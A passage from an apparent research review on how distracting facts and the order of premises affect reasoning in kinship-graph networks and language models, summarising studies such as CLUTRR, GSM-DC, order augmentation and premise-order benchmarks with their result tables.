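| Clean | Graph attention | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
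| Supporting | LSTM | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Supporting | Graph attention | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Irrelevant | LSTM | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Irrelevant | Graph attention | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Disconnected | LSTM | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Disconnected | Graph attention | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The LSTM generalizes from irrelevant noise to disconnected noise and vice versa, but not from either to supporting noise. When trained on supporting noise, it doesn't generalize to any other kind of data. The other recurrent networks behave much the same. Averaged over all six networks, training on supporting noise gave scores of 0.93 on that noise, 0.20 on irrelevant noise, 0.30 on disconnected noise and 0.11 on clean facts. Training on disconnected noise gave average scores of 0.97 on irrelevant noise, 0.25 on supporting noise and 0.24 on clean facts.

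The graph attention network never scored below 0.74, but its noise-trained versions did worse than the clean-trained one in all twelve comparisons, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly. Each training set has its own test stories, which may explain small differences between rows.

Other graph models were less stable. SGCN scored 0.36 on supporting noise after clean training and 0.01 after training on disconnected noise. GCN's score fell from 0.70 to 0.31. Supporting noise adds loops, which neither type of training data contains, and training on disconnected noise seems to have made loops harder for these networks.

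### What the networks may have learned instead

The losses on clean facts suggest that the recurrent networks did not learn to select the relevant facts. They may have learned the layout of one type of noisy list.

Suppose a list contains (Donald, father, Michael), (Michael, sister, Dorothy) and (Dorothy, mother, Ruth). For the query (Donald, Dorothy), the answer is "aunt" and the third fact is noise, whereas for (Donald, Ruth), the answer is "grandmother" and all three facts are needed. The two items differ only in the query, but these sequence networks encode the facts without it, so they cannot use it to select the relevant facts.

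When a network trains only on irrelevant noise, such a list appears only with the first query. The network can learn to ignore the last fact and will then answer "aunt" when the question is about Ruth. This fits the LSTM's fall from 1.00 to 0.51 on clean facts. But the conflict can't be complete, because the bidirectional LSTM scored 0.79 on clean facts after the same training. Noise can also branch off at Donald's end of the chain, which gives the list a different shape.

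Disconnected noise does not create this conflict, since the names alone show that Alice and Peter have no link to the others. But if the noise is a single fact, every three-fact list in training contains a two-fact chain and one fact to ignore. A network can fit that data without ever using all three facts, but a clean chain with k = 3 requires all three. List length may also explain why training on either irrelevant or disconnected noise carries over to the other. Both kinds of noise can be a single fact, while a supporting loop like the one through Ruth takes two, so supporting noise may produce longer lists.

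Mixed training should remove these regularities. The training set would include clean lists and every type of noise, with varying numbers of noise facts at random positions. A three-fact list could then be either a whole chain or a shorter chain with an extra fact, and the network could not tell which from length or position. It would have to compare the names in the facts with those in the query. Mixed data alone may not be enough for the 2022 sequence networks, because their final layer cannot make that comparison. Mixed data should help more in a model that reads the question and the facts together.

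To test whether such training teaches selection, an experimenter would have to train a network on every type of noise but one, such as loops, and then test it on the type left out. Li and Minervini trained each network on a single type of noise, so their results cannot show the effect of training on a mixture.

### Text models gained little in 2019

Sinha and colleagues had already trained models on noisy stories in 2019 and concluded that only the graph attention network improved consistently. They tested each model on the type of noise it was trained on. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost compared with the same kind of model trained on clean stories.

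| Model | Supporting | Irrelevant | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM with attention | −9 | −19 | +8 |
| BiLSTM with averaging | +2 | −24 | +12 |
| Relation network | +10 | −9 | −5 |
| MAC | −6 | −13 | −19 |
| BERT | +4 | +1 | −7 |
| BERT with an LSTM | −9 | −2 | −3 |
| Graph attention | +74 | +42 | +16 |

The text models lost accuracy in 12 of 18 cases, even though they were tested on the same noise they had trained on. The graph attention network made large gains partly because its accuracy was low to begin with. In the 2022 study, a network of the same name already handled all three types of noise after training on clean data, so it had no room to improve.

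The 2022 results for text models are more mixed. When trained on clean stories, the relation network scored between 0.52 and 0.63 on the four types of test. Training on supporting noise raised its scores to 0.72 on clean stories, 0.74 on supporting noise, 0.69 on irrelevant noise and 0.68 on disconnected noise. Training on disconnected noise lowered them to between 0.35 and 0.47.

All the text models trained on supporting noise scored above the LSTM's 0.13 on clean items, possibly because the crowd-written stories do not present facts in a fixed order, so a text model has less of a layout to learn. The text models also started from much lower scores on clean stories, so their scores had less room to fall.

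### Language models trained with distractors

Since 2025, researchers have run similar experiments on language models, mostly with mathematics problems. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the kinship studies. Its benchmark, GSM-DC, generates each problem from a graph, as CLUTRR does. The nodes are quantities, such as the number of supermarkets on a campus, and the edges show which quantities determine which others. A program sets the path to the answer, adds quantities that are not on it, turns everything into template sentences, and shuffles the relevant sentences with the rest. All arithmetic is modulo 5, so 4 times 4 is 1 and large numbers cannot cause errors.

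Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on 30,000 worked solutions with up to 15 steps. They compared clean problems with problems that had light, medium, hard or mixed amounts of distraction. For a two-step problem, "light" means up to two unneeded quantities and "hard" means at least five. A solution counts as correct only if every equation in it is right and uses quantities the model has already worked out. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions.

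| Training problems | Noisy, up to 15 steps | Clean, up to 15 steps | Noisy, 16–22 steps | Clean, 16–22 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 35.9 | 82.0 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| Light | 64.8 | 67.3 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 69.4 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Hard | 78.0 | 82.3 | 18.6 | 19.9 |
| Mixed | 73.2 | 78.1 | 15.3 | 15.6 |

Training the language model on hard distractors more than doubled its accuracy on noisy problems without lowering its accuracy on clean ones. This result is much better than the LSTM's on kinship triples. The language model reads the question together with the facts, and its training solutions show which quantities to use at each step, whereas a kinship label gives only the final answer.

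Training on light distractors was enough to remove most of the sensitivity to distractors. On problems of up to 15 steps, distractors lowered the clean-trained model's accuracy by 46 points, but lowered each noise-trained model's accuracy by only 3 to 5 points. These drops support a narrower claim than Yang and colleagues' conclusion that training on hard distractors gives the greatest robustness. The model trained on hard distractors stands out because it solved more problems both with and without distractors.

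Training with light distractors lowers scores on clean problems by 15 points, while training with hard ones doesn't lower them at all. This is hard to explain, since the light training set is the most similar to the clean one. Each test has thousands of problems, so chance in the test items can't account for the drop. Variation between training runs might, but the published tables don't give the spread across repeated runs.

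The gains also extend to other amounts of noise. The model trained on light distractors got 60.6% right on hard ones, and the model trained on hard distractors got 78.4% right on light ones. But the same generator made the distractors for training and testing, so these figures do not show whether the gains would extend to an unfamiliar type of distractor. Yang and colleagues use "out of distribution" to mean problems that need more steps, and every model did poorly on those. Choosing among candidate steps with a separately trained scoring model raised the best score on the noisy versions of these longer problems from 18.6% to 24.2%.

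Adding clean problems to the mixed training set did not help on noisy tests, where accuracy was 70.0% with them and 73.2% without them. Noisy training already preserved most of the accuracy on clean problems, so clean examples were less necessary than in the kinship networks.

Two studies from 2026 found limits to training on worked examples. *Reasoning Shift* trained a model on examples containing up to 16,000 tokens of unrelated text, to stop it from shortening its reasoning when a prompt included such text. On mathematics problems with 16,000 or 32,000 unrelated tokens, the model's reasoning stayed close to its normal length, but its accuracy was still lower than without the unrelated text.

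*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts, made models more robust to noisy contexts, while supervised fine-tuning, meaning further training on example answers, did not. However, models often earned the reward for a correct final answer without filtering out the noise. Adding a reward for identifying the useful information improved results with every type of distractor and every model compared. CLUTRR would allow the same approach because its records list the chain of facts behind each answer, so a trainer could reward a model for naming them.

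*DAGGER* (2026) tests selection more strictly by keeping added distractors out of training. Its models learn to write a mathematics problem as a graph and mark the unneeded quantities in it, and are then tested on problems with many more distractors than those in training. A model therefore cannot succeed just by learning what the test's inserted sentences look like.

### Training on several orders of the same facts

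Order augmentation applies the same idea to the order in which facts are listed. For a kinship item, the trainer shuffles the facts at random, keeping each triple intact and leaving the query and answer unchanged. The trainer then adds the reordered copy to the training set.

The reordered copies make the left-to-right shortcut unreliable. In chain order, "father, sister" means "aunt" and "sister, father" means "father". Once both families also appear in the swapped order, each pair of words goes with "aunt" half the time and with "father" half the time. A network that ignores the names can do no better than 50% on these items, so training now favors using them. This effect is weaker on some longer chains, such as the story about Brett and Jim, where the shortcut still gives the right answer for four of the six orders.

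The ideal training loss would average over every order:

L = (1/k!) Σ_π loss(f(x_π(1), ..., x_π(k)), y)

Here y is the correct answer, which is the same for every order π. Computing the whole sum takes 6 passes through the network for an item with three facts and 3,628,800 for one with ten. A single random order gives an unbiased estimate of the average, so the trainer can draw a new order each time an item comes up, with almost no extra computation. Li and Minervini's networks went through their training data 100 times. With a new order each time, a three-fact item would almost certainly appear in all six orders. For a ten-fact item, 100 draws cover fewer than 3 in 100,000 orders, and the network has to generalise to the rest.

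Neither of the two main CLUTRR studies trained on reordered triples, so the effect on these networks is unknown. If the recurrent networks score high on ten-fact chains because they use the left-to-right rule, training on reordered triples may make them more reliable on shuffled short lists but less accurate on long chains.

### Reordered premises in logic problems

*Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest test of order augmentation. The test used three sets of logic problems, FOLIO, RuleTaker and LogicNLI, in which a model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. Each model trained on about 1,000 problems from one set, mixed with ordinary conversations. The problems appeared either in their original order only or with one shuffled copy of each. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the three sets.

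| Model | Training | Original order | Shuffled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | Original only | 62.9 | 61.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3, 8B | With shuffled copies | 70.7 | 69.0 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2, 13B | Original only | 54.9 | 52.9 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2, 13B | With shuffled copies | 63.1 | 62.6 | 0.5 |
| Mistral, 7B | Original only | 44.2 | 44.5 | −0.2 |
| Mistral, 7B | With shuffled copies | 58.7 | 58.4 | 0.3 |

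Training with shuffled copies raised accuracy by 7 to 14 points, about equally in the original and shuffled orders. The accuracy gap between the two orders was small from the start and narrowed clearly only for Llama 2. The copies therefore improved these models' logic much more than they reduced any dependence on order. The flip rate, which is how often reordering the input changes an answer, would show whether individual answers also became more consistent.

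Models trained with shuffled copies still did better when He and colleagues compared models after the same number of training steps, so more training does not explain the gain. The varied copies may make it harder for a model to memorise the wording of 1,000 problems, which would improve its answers whatever the input order.

Mistral's gain is large partly because its baseline did so poorly. When trained only on the original order, Mistral scored 52.9% on RuleTaker, which has two possible answers, and 25.2% on LogicNLI, which has four. Both scores are close to chance, and its average was slightly lower than before training.

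To see how strongly to shuffle, He and colleagues used the Kendall tau coefficient,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where n is the number of premises, C is the number of pairs that keep their relative order and D the number that change it. A value of 1 means the original order and −1 a complete reversal. They trained each model on RuleTaker copies from ten narrow bands of τ and on fully random copies. Random shuffling gave the best score in five of six comparisons.

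The results by band are erratic, however. Mistral scored 69% with copies from the band at −0.2, 51% with those at 0 and 69% with those at 0.2. A slightly different shuffle should not cause an 18-point dip, so some training runs probably failed. For the same reason, a gain of a few points from a single run is weak evidence of improvement.

On RuleTaker, adding more shuffled copies of each problem improved accuracy only up to a point. Accuracy on problems in their original order rose from 77.3% with one shuffled copy per problem to 83.5% with three, then fell to 77.7% with five. Accuracy on shuffled problems peaked at 83.6% with four copies.

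### Reordering the steps of a proof

Models that write out their reasoning also learn an order of steps from their training examples. Some steps can change places and others can't. Take the chain (Anna, son, Ben), (Ben, brother, Carl), (Carl, wife, Dora), (Dora, daughter, Eve). One solution has three steps:

1. Carl is Anna's son, because he is Ben's brother.
2. Eve is Carl's daughter, because she is his wife's daughter.
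3. Eve is Anna's granddaughter.

Step 3 depends on steps 1 and 2, which do not depend on each other, so only two of the 3! = 6 possible orders are valid.

He and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a language model, write a solution to each logic problem and list which earlier steps each step uses. These links form a directed acyclic graph, a set of arrows with no loops. A program first collects the steps that need no earlier result, then repeatedly adds those that need only steps already collected, varying the order among steps that are free to move. The team added one reordered solution for each problem that allowed it, giving about 600 extra examples per data set. This raised average scores by 1 to 5 points over training on the original solutions, a smaller gain than from shuffling premises. The starting scores were higher for all three models, so less room to improve may explain part of the difference.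 Llama 2, for example, began at 64.6% in the original order when trained on written solutions, compared with 54.9% when trained on answers alone.

When He and colleagues shuffled the steps without regard to their dependencies, Llama 3's accuracy on shuffled FOLIO problems was 7.6 points lower than with valid reorderings, and Llama 2's was 4.7 points lower. Mistral's hardly changed. The loss was usually smaller on the other two data sets, where more of the solutions consist of independent steps. The team measured how freely a solution's steps can be reordered by dividing the number of valid orders by the number of all orders. The solution about Anna and Eve has a value of 2/6, or about 0.33. Half of the FOLIO solutions were below 0.1.

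Shuffling premises and steps together gave worse results than shuffling steps alone in 15 of 18 comparisons. He et al. suggest that shuffling both makes the examples harder to learn from because the model has to match up two changing orders at once.

### Penalising dependence on order

An older method from 2020 trains for invariance directly. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss of recurrent networks. It builds on their result that a recurrent network ignores order if swapping two successive inputs never changes its state. The penalty is

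R = E[(f(s, x_1, x_2) − f(s, x_2, x_1))²],

where s is a state that the network reaches after reading part of a training example, x_1 and x_2 are two further inputs, and E is the average over random samples. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus λR, and the trainer chooses λ to set how strongly to discourage dependence on order.

In the one-number network h_t = c·h_(t−1) + x_t, the state after reading a then b differs from the state after reading b then a by (1 − c)(b − a). The penalty averages the square of this difference, so it equals (1 − c)² times the average of (b − a)². With c = 0.5 and the inputs 1 and 3, it is 0.25 × 4 = 1. Training can reduce the penalty by moving c towards 1.

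This check takes little computation. For a kinship list, the network would read two triples in both orders, which adds 12 symbols to the facts that led to s. Averaging over all orders of a ten-fact list would mean reading more than 100 million symbols. Because the penalty is only one term in the loss, the network can keep some dependence on order where the task needs it. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues reported better results with this penalty than with networks that are invariant by design, but they tested it on lists of numbers and sets of points in space, not on relations between people.

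The penalty is stricter than the kinship task because it compares internal states, while the task only requires the same answer. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026) gives a reason to distinguish matching internal states from matching answers. Tao gave 16 language models problems such as finding G(F(3)) from a shuffled list of rules that included F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2 and others that were not needed. Each of 100 problems appeared in the same 50 orders. Tao then measured how far apart the models' average internal states were for different orders, relative to the variation between problems in the same order.

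The models that answered more accurately also had internal states that differed more between input orders. The rank correlations were 0.86 and 0.73 for two-step problems and 0.62 for three-step problems, although the three-step result was inconclusive once Tao adjusted for model size. These correlations don't show that representing order helps, but they do show that good answers on shuffled lists don't require identical internal states. Forcing the states to match may therefore remove information that a model could use. Penalizing differences between the predicted answers instead would still let the states differ.

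### Swapping genders in training stories

Counterfactual augmentation changes one detail in a training example and corrects the answer if the change affects it. In Donald's story, making Dorothy a man changes "sister" to "brother" and the answer from "aunt" to "uncle". Replacing Donald's father with his mother changes the story but not the answer. A chain of k facts has k + 1 people, so changing one person's gender at a time gives k + 1 extra copies. Using every combination of genders would give up to 2,048 versions of a ten-fact chain.

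Neither Sinha and colleagues nor Li and Minervini trained on such copies, so the effect on their networks is unmeasured. But the structure of the data shows that gender swaps on clean lists in chain order would not remove the shortcut of copying the gender of the last relation word, because that shortcut still works after any swap.

Gender swaps become useful when an extra fact comes last. If the list ends with (Dorothy, son, Kevin), changing only Kevin into a girl doesn't change the answer, "aunt", so a network that copies the last gender gets one of the two versions wrong. Swapping everyone's gender at once is less useful. It turns "sister, son" with the answer "aunt" into "brother, daughter" with the answer "uncle", and a network that always chooses the opposite of the last gender gets both right.

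Some swaps are impossible under CLUTRR's rules. Every couple in the data consists of a man and a woman, so if the extra fact is (Dorothy, husband, Peter), Peter's gender is evidence of Dorothy's, and Peter can't become a woman unless Dorothy becomes a man.

In prose, a model may also use pronouns or first names as cues. Balancing only the kinship words leaves those cues in place, much as balancing words such as "not" left other cues in the commonsense benchmark. A fair test would therefore balance one cue in training, mislead the model with another, and check that accuracy on unaltered stories has not fallen.

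## Large language models given the same premises in a different order

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) found in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that leading models of the time often coped poorly with reordered premises, even though they learn from ordinary text, where related statements can come in almost any order. The researchers tested four models from 2023 on logic problems in which only the order of the rules changed. In the worst cases, accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points.

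### Rules in the order of the proof

Each problem lists facts in invented words, such as "Alice is duve", and rules such as "If duve, then dax". The model must prove a conclusion about Alice and name the fact or rule it uses at each step. Because the conclusion always follows, a model could be right every time by answering "true", so Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if the whole proof is valid.

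In the forward order, the rules appear in the order in which the proof needs them, like kinship facts in chain order. Chen and colleagues compared other orders with this one using the Kendall tau coefficient, τ, which He and colleagues later used for training data. The forward order has τ = 1 and its reverse has τ = −1. Each proof needs 4 to 12 rules, and there are 200 problems at each length. The table shows the percentage of valid proofs on problems that need 12 rules and contain no unneeded ones.

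| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best in the forward order, but their results differed on the other orders. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the order of the rules moved further from that of the proof. GPT-4-turbo did worst on the mildest shuffle and fairly well on a complete reversal, perhaps because a reversed list suits backward chaining from the conclusion to the facts. With only four rules, GPT-4-turbo scored about 99% in every order, so order made a difference only on longer, harder problems.

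The models' tendency to apply the rules in the order listed may explain the errors. When the next rule needed something they had not yet proved, they often stated it as a fact anyway. PaLM 2-L invented facts in 8.5% of its answers when the rules were in forward order and in 30% when they were reversed. Working through the rules in order resembles the left-to-right shortcut in kinship lists, except that here the model has to invent a fact to continue.

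Chen and colleagues also checked whether the models overlooked rules in the middle of the prompt. They gave PaLM 2-L eight needed rules and ten distracting ones, and placed the needed rules at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Accuracy was 67% to 68% in the forward order and 39% to 40% in the backward order, regardless of where the needed rules were placed. These prompts had at most 300 tokens, so placement could still affect accuracy in longer ones.

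Distracting rules made the problems harder in every order. The table again covers proofs that need 12 rules, and "shuffled" is the average for τ = 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

| Distracting rules | GPT-4-turbo, forward | GPT-4-turbo, shuffled | PaLM 2-L, forward | PaLM 2-L, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5 | 80.8 | 88.0 | 66.5 |
| 5 | 80.5 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 38.2 |
| 10 | 57.5 | 40.0 | 36.5 | 18.2 |

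Chen and colleagues conclude that distracting rules magnify the effect of order. In percentage points, the drop from forward accuracy grows with five distracting rules, then shrinks with ten, when forward accuracy is already lower. As a share of forward accuracy, the drop keeps growing, from 16% to 30% for GPT-4-turbo and from 24% to 50% for PaLM 2-L.

### Word problems told in another order

Chen and colleagues also built a more natural test, R-GSM. They took 220 problems of at least five sentences from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and rewrote each with its sentences in a different order but the same answer. The last two columns of the table give approximate numbers of problems, calculated from the published percentages.

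| Model | Original | Reordered | Problems lost | Problems gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% | 21 | 1 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% | 45 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% | 52 | 18 |

These drops probably overstate the effect of a random reordering, because R-GSM contains more orders that cause failures than chance would produce. To help with the rewriting, a program tried different orders of each problem until a model failed on one, and the team could use that order if it preserved the answer.

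Sentence order also carries information in a story. In one R-GSM problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills. After getting home, he spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The problem mentions only at the end that he lost 10 bills on the way home. Those 10 bills should be subtracted from the original 50, which gives an answer of 240, but a model that subtracts them at the end gets 290. All four models solved the original problem but failed this reordered version. A human reader could easily make the same mistake, because stories usually tell events in the order they happen. Mistakes about time made up 45% of GPT-4-turbo's errors on problems it had solved in their original order. Kinship triples contain no such information, so the logic problems are the better comparison for them.

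### Newer models

Order effects also appear in models released after 2023. *The Order Effect* (2025) reports that shuffling the input changed the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and that longer inputs were usually more affected.

Jiang and Zhai (2026) found that reshuffling the facts about people in a line changed the accuracy of the GPT models they tested by at most 1.4 points. In Jwa and colleagues' study, shuffling CLUTRR triples reduced accuracy much more, perhaps because the triples, unlike the facts about the line, started in chain order.

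GPT-4-turbo's results in 2024 support this explanation. Its accuracy was 12 to 20 points higher in the forward order than in the other four orders, which differed by at most 8.5 points. A test that compared only random orders would have missed most of the model's sensitivity to order. The 2026 studies also used different models and tasks, so the explanation still needs a direct test that gives current GPT models the facts about the line from front to back and then shuffled.

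### Two premises in either order

Swapping just two premises can change a model's answer. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models on default reasoning, which uses generalisations that allow exceptions. For example, "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" make it reasonable to infer that Tweety flies, unless Tweety turns out to be a penguin. Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked the models yes-or-no questions about such inferences, and for three inference patterns they also swapped the two premises.

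The direction of the effect varied. On the Tweety pattern, models usually did better with the fact about Tweety first, but when the prompt included worked examples, they often did better with the generalisation first. In another pattern, the premises "Adults have driving licenses" and "Mary doesn't have a driving license" lead to the conclusion "Mary isn't an adult". The GPT-4o models did better with the premise about Mary first, but the GPT-4 Turbo models did worse, and one of them fell below chance. An average over all models could therefore show almost no effect even if order affected most of them.

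Code Llama 13B showed the largest change. Swapping the premises raised its score from 0% to about 80% on inferences such as "Sparrows are birds, birds fly, so sparrows fly". The correct answer was always "yes", so the model never answered "yes" when the premises were in their original order. The swap may have changed the model's preferred answer without improving its logic.

In other problems, one order makes a particular mistake more likely. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give an example about cards in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*. Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. About 60% of people in an earlier study said it followed that Mary has an ace, but it doesn't, because Sally could have a king in the second case too.

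Richardson and colleagues explain this with the erotetic theory of reasoning, in which people reason by raising questions and eliminating possible answers. The "either...or" premise sets up two alternatives, and the premise about Sally's king seems to match the first, so people drop the second too early. If the premise about Sally's king comes first, there are no alternatives yet to eliminate.

Thirty-eight models answered 383 problems that were generated from the theory and on which it predicts a fallacy. Reversing the premises turned between 20% and 88% of a model's fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model, with 68% for GPT-4.5 and 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The drop in fallacies was statistically significant for 27 of the 38.

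The generator kept only problems whose original order was expected to mislead, so these results don't show that reversing premises improves reasoning in general. The percentages also cover only problems that a model first got wrong, and some of those answers might have changed if the same prompt had been run again. The significance tests are better evidence because they compare how often the fallacy occurred in each order.

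### Order effects in people

People are also sensitive to premise order. Chen and colleagues cite a 2000 study in which people preferred an order that let them draw a conclusion after each premise, without going back. The models' preference for the forward order is similar.

Girotto and colleagues studied how premise order affects people's reasoning in experiments from 1997. If the rule is that a lamp is lit whenever a switch is on, people told that the switch is on infer that the lamp is lit about equally well whether they read the rule or the fact first. Inferring from an unlit lamp that the switch is off is harder, and people do better when they read that the lamp is unlit before they read the rule. In the example about Mary's driving license, the GPT-4o models showed the same pattern, whereas GPT-4 Turbo showed the opposite one.

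Chen and colleagues conclude that language models are much more susceptible to premise order than people are. But they did not test people on the problems they gave the models, and the experiments from 1997 varied the order of a rule and a fact, not the order of many rules. People who had to chain 12 rules in invented words without pen and paper might also do much better with the rules in forward order. A fair comparison would give people and models the same shuffled problems.

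### Graphs with their edges in different orders

The closest tests to kinship reasoning give a language model a graph as a list of edges, such as "(0, 1), (1, 3), (3, 5)", and ask a question about it. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared random lists with several systematic orders, including breadth-first and depth-first, in *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?* A breadth-first list covers all the edges around one node before moving outwards; a depth-first list follows a path as far as possible before going back. For a single kinship chain, a depth-first list that starts at one end is in chain order.

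The table shows the accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo in per cent, averaged over five styles of prompt.

| Task | Random | Breadth-first | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two nodes connected? | 78.4 | 89.4 | 85.2 |
| Does the graph contain a cycle? | 64.5 | 72.7 | 67.9 |
| Find a path that visits every node once | 31.5 | 42.9 | 52.4 |
| Put nodes in an order that respects all arrows | 46.9 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
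| Find the shortest path | 30.1 | 51.3 | 45.4 |

Both systematic orders beat the random one on every task, and the best order depended on the task. Depth-first lists helped most with finding the path that visits every node, perhaps because such a list can contain long stretches of that path. A program has to search the graph to produce these orders, so it does part of the task before the model receives the list.

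In *Lost in Serialization*, Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 49 tasks and 100 graphs per task. They compared Qwen2.5 models with G1, a version of the same models with extra training on graph problems. They also tested gpt-oss, a family of larger open models from OpenAI. The models always chose the most probable next word, so differences between orders could not come from random sampling.

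One comparison suggests why shuffling lowers accuracy. A sorted list groups edges by their first node. Herbst and colleagues shuffled the edges only within these groups, and then shuffled the entire list. The table gives percentage accuracy for models with 7 billion parameters, and the shuffled scores are averages over ten random orders.

| Model and task | Sorted | Shuffled within groups | Fully shuffled |
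|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, list a node's neighbours | 72.0 | 72.2 | 52.1 |
| G1, list a node's neighbours | 100.0 | 98.5 | 84.7 |
| Qwen, detect a cycle | 53.0 | 58.2 | 53.9 |
| G1, detect a cycle | 86.0 | 85.1 | 73.5 |

Shuffling within groups hardly lowered accuracy, but breaking up the groups lowered G1's accuracy by a further 12 to 14 points. To find all of a node's neighbours in a fully shuffled list, a model has to search the whole list. When the prompt gave each node followed by all its neighbours, G1 still listed neighbours correctly 96.2% of the time with everything shuffled. Keeping related facts together therefore seems to matter more than their exact order.

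Herbst and colleagues describe the specially trained G1 models as the most brittle, but G1 also started from higher accuracy. On the benchmark's original lists, the 7-billion-parameter G1 averaged 69% over all tasks, compared with 34% for the Qwen model. Qwen scored close to chance on the cycle task in every order, and it lost more points than G1 on the neighbour task.

The extra training did teach G1 some unreliable cues. In one task, the model must pair up nodes from two groups, and the benchmark always numbers all the nodes in one group before those in the other. When Herbst and colleagues renumbered the nodes at random, performance dropped because G1 had learned to rely on the numbering. Models might have relied on people's numbers in the kinship networks in the same way.

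*GraphSOS* (2025) also gives an example for GraphGPT, a language model already trained on graphs. The model classified a paper in a citation network correctly with one order of the description and incorrectly with another. This is a single example, so it does not show how often order changes the answer.

### A branching test for small transformers

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, studied input order in small transformers not pretrained on text. Each input describes a star graph, in which several paths of equal length lead away from one start node. The model receives the start node, the end node of one path and a list of all edges, and must write out the path between the two nodes. In kinship terms, this is a chain with irrelevant noise attached to one of the people in the query.

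The first step is the hard part because every branch looks the same at the start node, and the model must work backwards from the target to find the right one. With fully shuffled edges, models with ordinary training did no better than guessing, even on graphs with nine nodes. Models could learn the task when Frydenlund kept the edges of each path in sequence but still mixed the paths together.

Frydenlund attributes part of the difference to the causal mask, because a model needs one method when an edge is listed before the next edge on the path and another when it is listed after. Models could still learn the task on small graphs with fully shuffled edges when, for example, some of the written path was hidden during training.

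### Internal states that keep track of order

Tao's September 2026 study of shuffled number rules suggests that a model's internal state can change with the order of the rules even when its answer does not. The problems mix a needed chain, such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, with distractor chains that use the same letters with other numbers and never connect to the needed chain.

Each of the three settings used 50 orders. One order put the needed rules first and in sequence, and the other 49 were random. The 16 models had 1 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and NVIDIA Ace families.

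To compare internal states, Tao averaged each model's hidden vectors over all the tokens of the prompt, before the model wrote any answer. Let h_(t,p) be the resulting vector for problem t in order p. Let μ_p be the average vector for all T problems in order p, and μ the average over all P orders. The permutation signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = [(1/P) Σ_p ‖μ_p − μ‖²] / [(1/PT) Σ_p Σ_t ‖h_(t,p) − μ_p‖² + ε],

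where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator measures how far apart the orders are on average. The denominator measures how much problems differ within the same order. Tao computed the ratio at each layer and averaged the results. If order had no effect on the vectors, the numerator would be exactly zero, because every order contains the same problems.

Across models, a higher ratio went with higher accuracy. The table shows the rank correlations, before and after Tao adjusted for model size.

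| Steps in the needed chain | Distractor chains | Rules in the prompt | Correlation | Adjusted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 7 | 16 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The adjusted result for three-step chains was inconclusive, with p = 0.078. Most models did poorly on these problems, which left fewer differences in accuracy to explain.

Two things may explain why accurate models keep track of order. The causal mask normally makes the average over the prompt depend on order, even if the final answer does not. The model may also need the positions, because to find G(7) in a shuffled list it has to locate the rule that contains it, and that rule is in a different place each time.

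The ratio needs careful reading. The table below shows invented internal states, each a single number, for two problems in two orders. Reordering changes the state by 2 in both problems.

| Case | Problem A, orders 1 and 2 | Problem B, orders 1 and 2 | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems far apart | 1, 3 | 5, 7 | 0.25 |
| Problems close together | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 4 |
| Problems move in opposite directions | 1, 3 | 7, 5 | 0 |

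The ratio can rise because a model's states differ more between orders or because they differ less between problems. It can be zero even when order changes every state, because it measures only shifts that the problems have in common. A high ratio is therefore evidence that a model's states depend on order, but a low ratio is not evidence that order has no effect.

Tao also averaged accuracy over all 50 orders, so the scores do not show how stable the answers were. Comparing internal states with answer stability would require the flip rate as well.

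The correlation also cannot show that representing order helps a model reason. Better training might improve accuracy and separate the orders more clearly, without either causing the other. Several of the models also derive from the same earlier models, so the 16 are not independent cases. Tao suggests altering the part of the internal state that represents order and checking whether the answers get worse.

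### Writing out the steps

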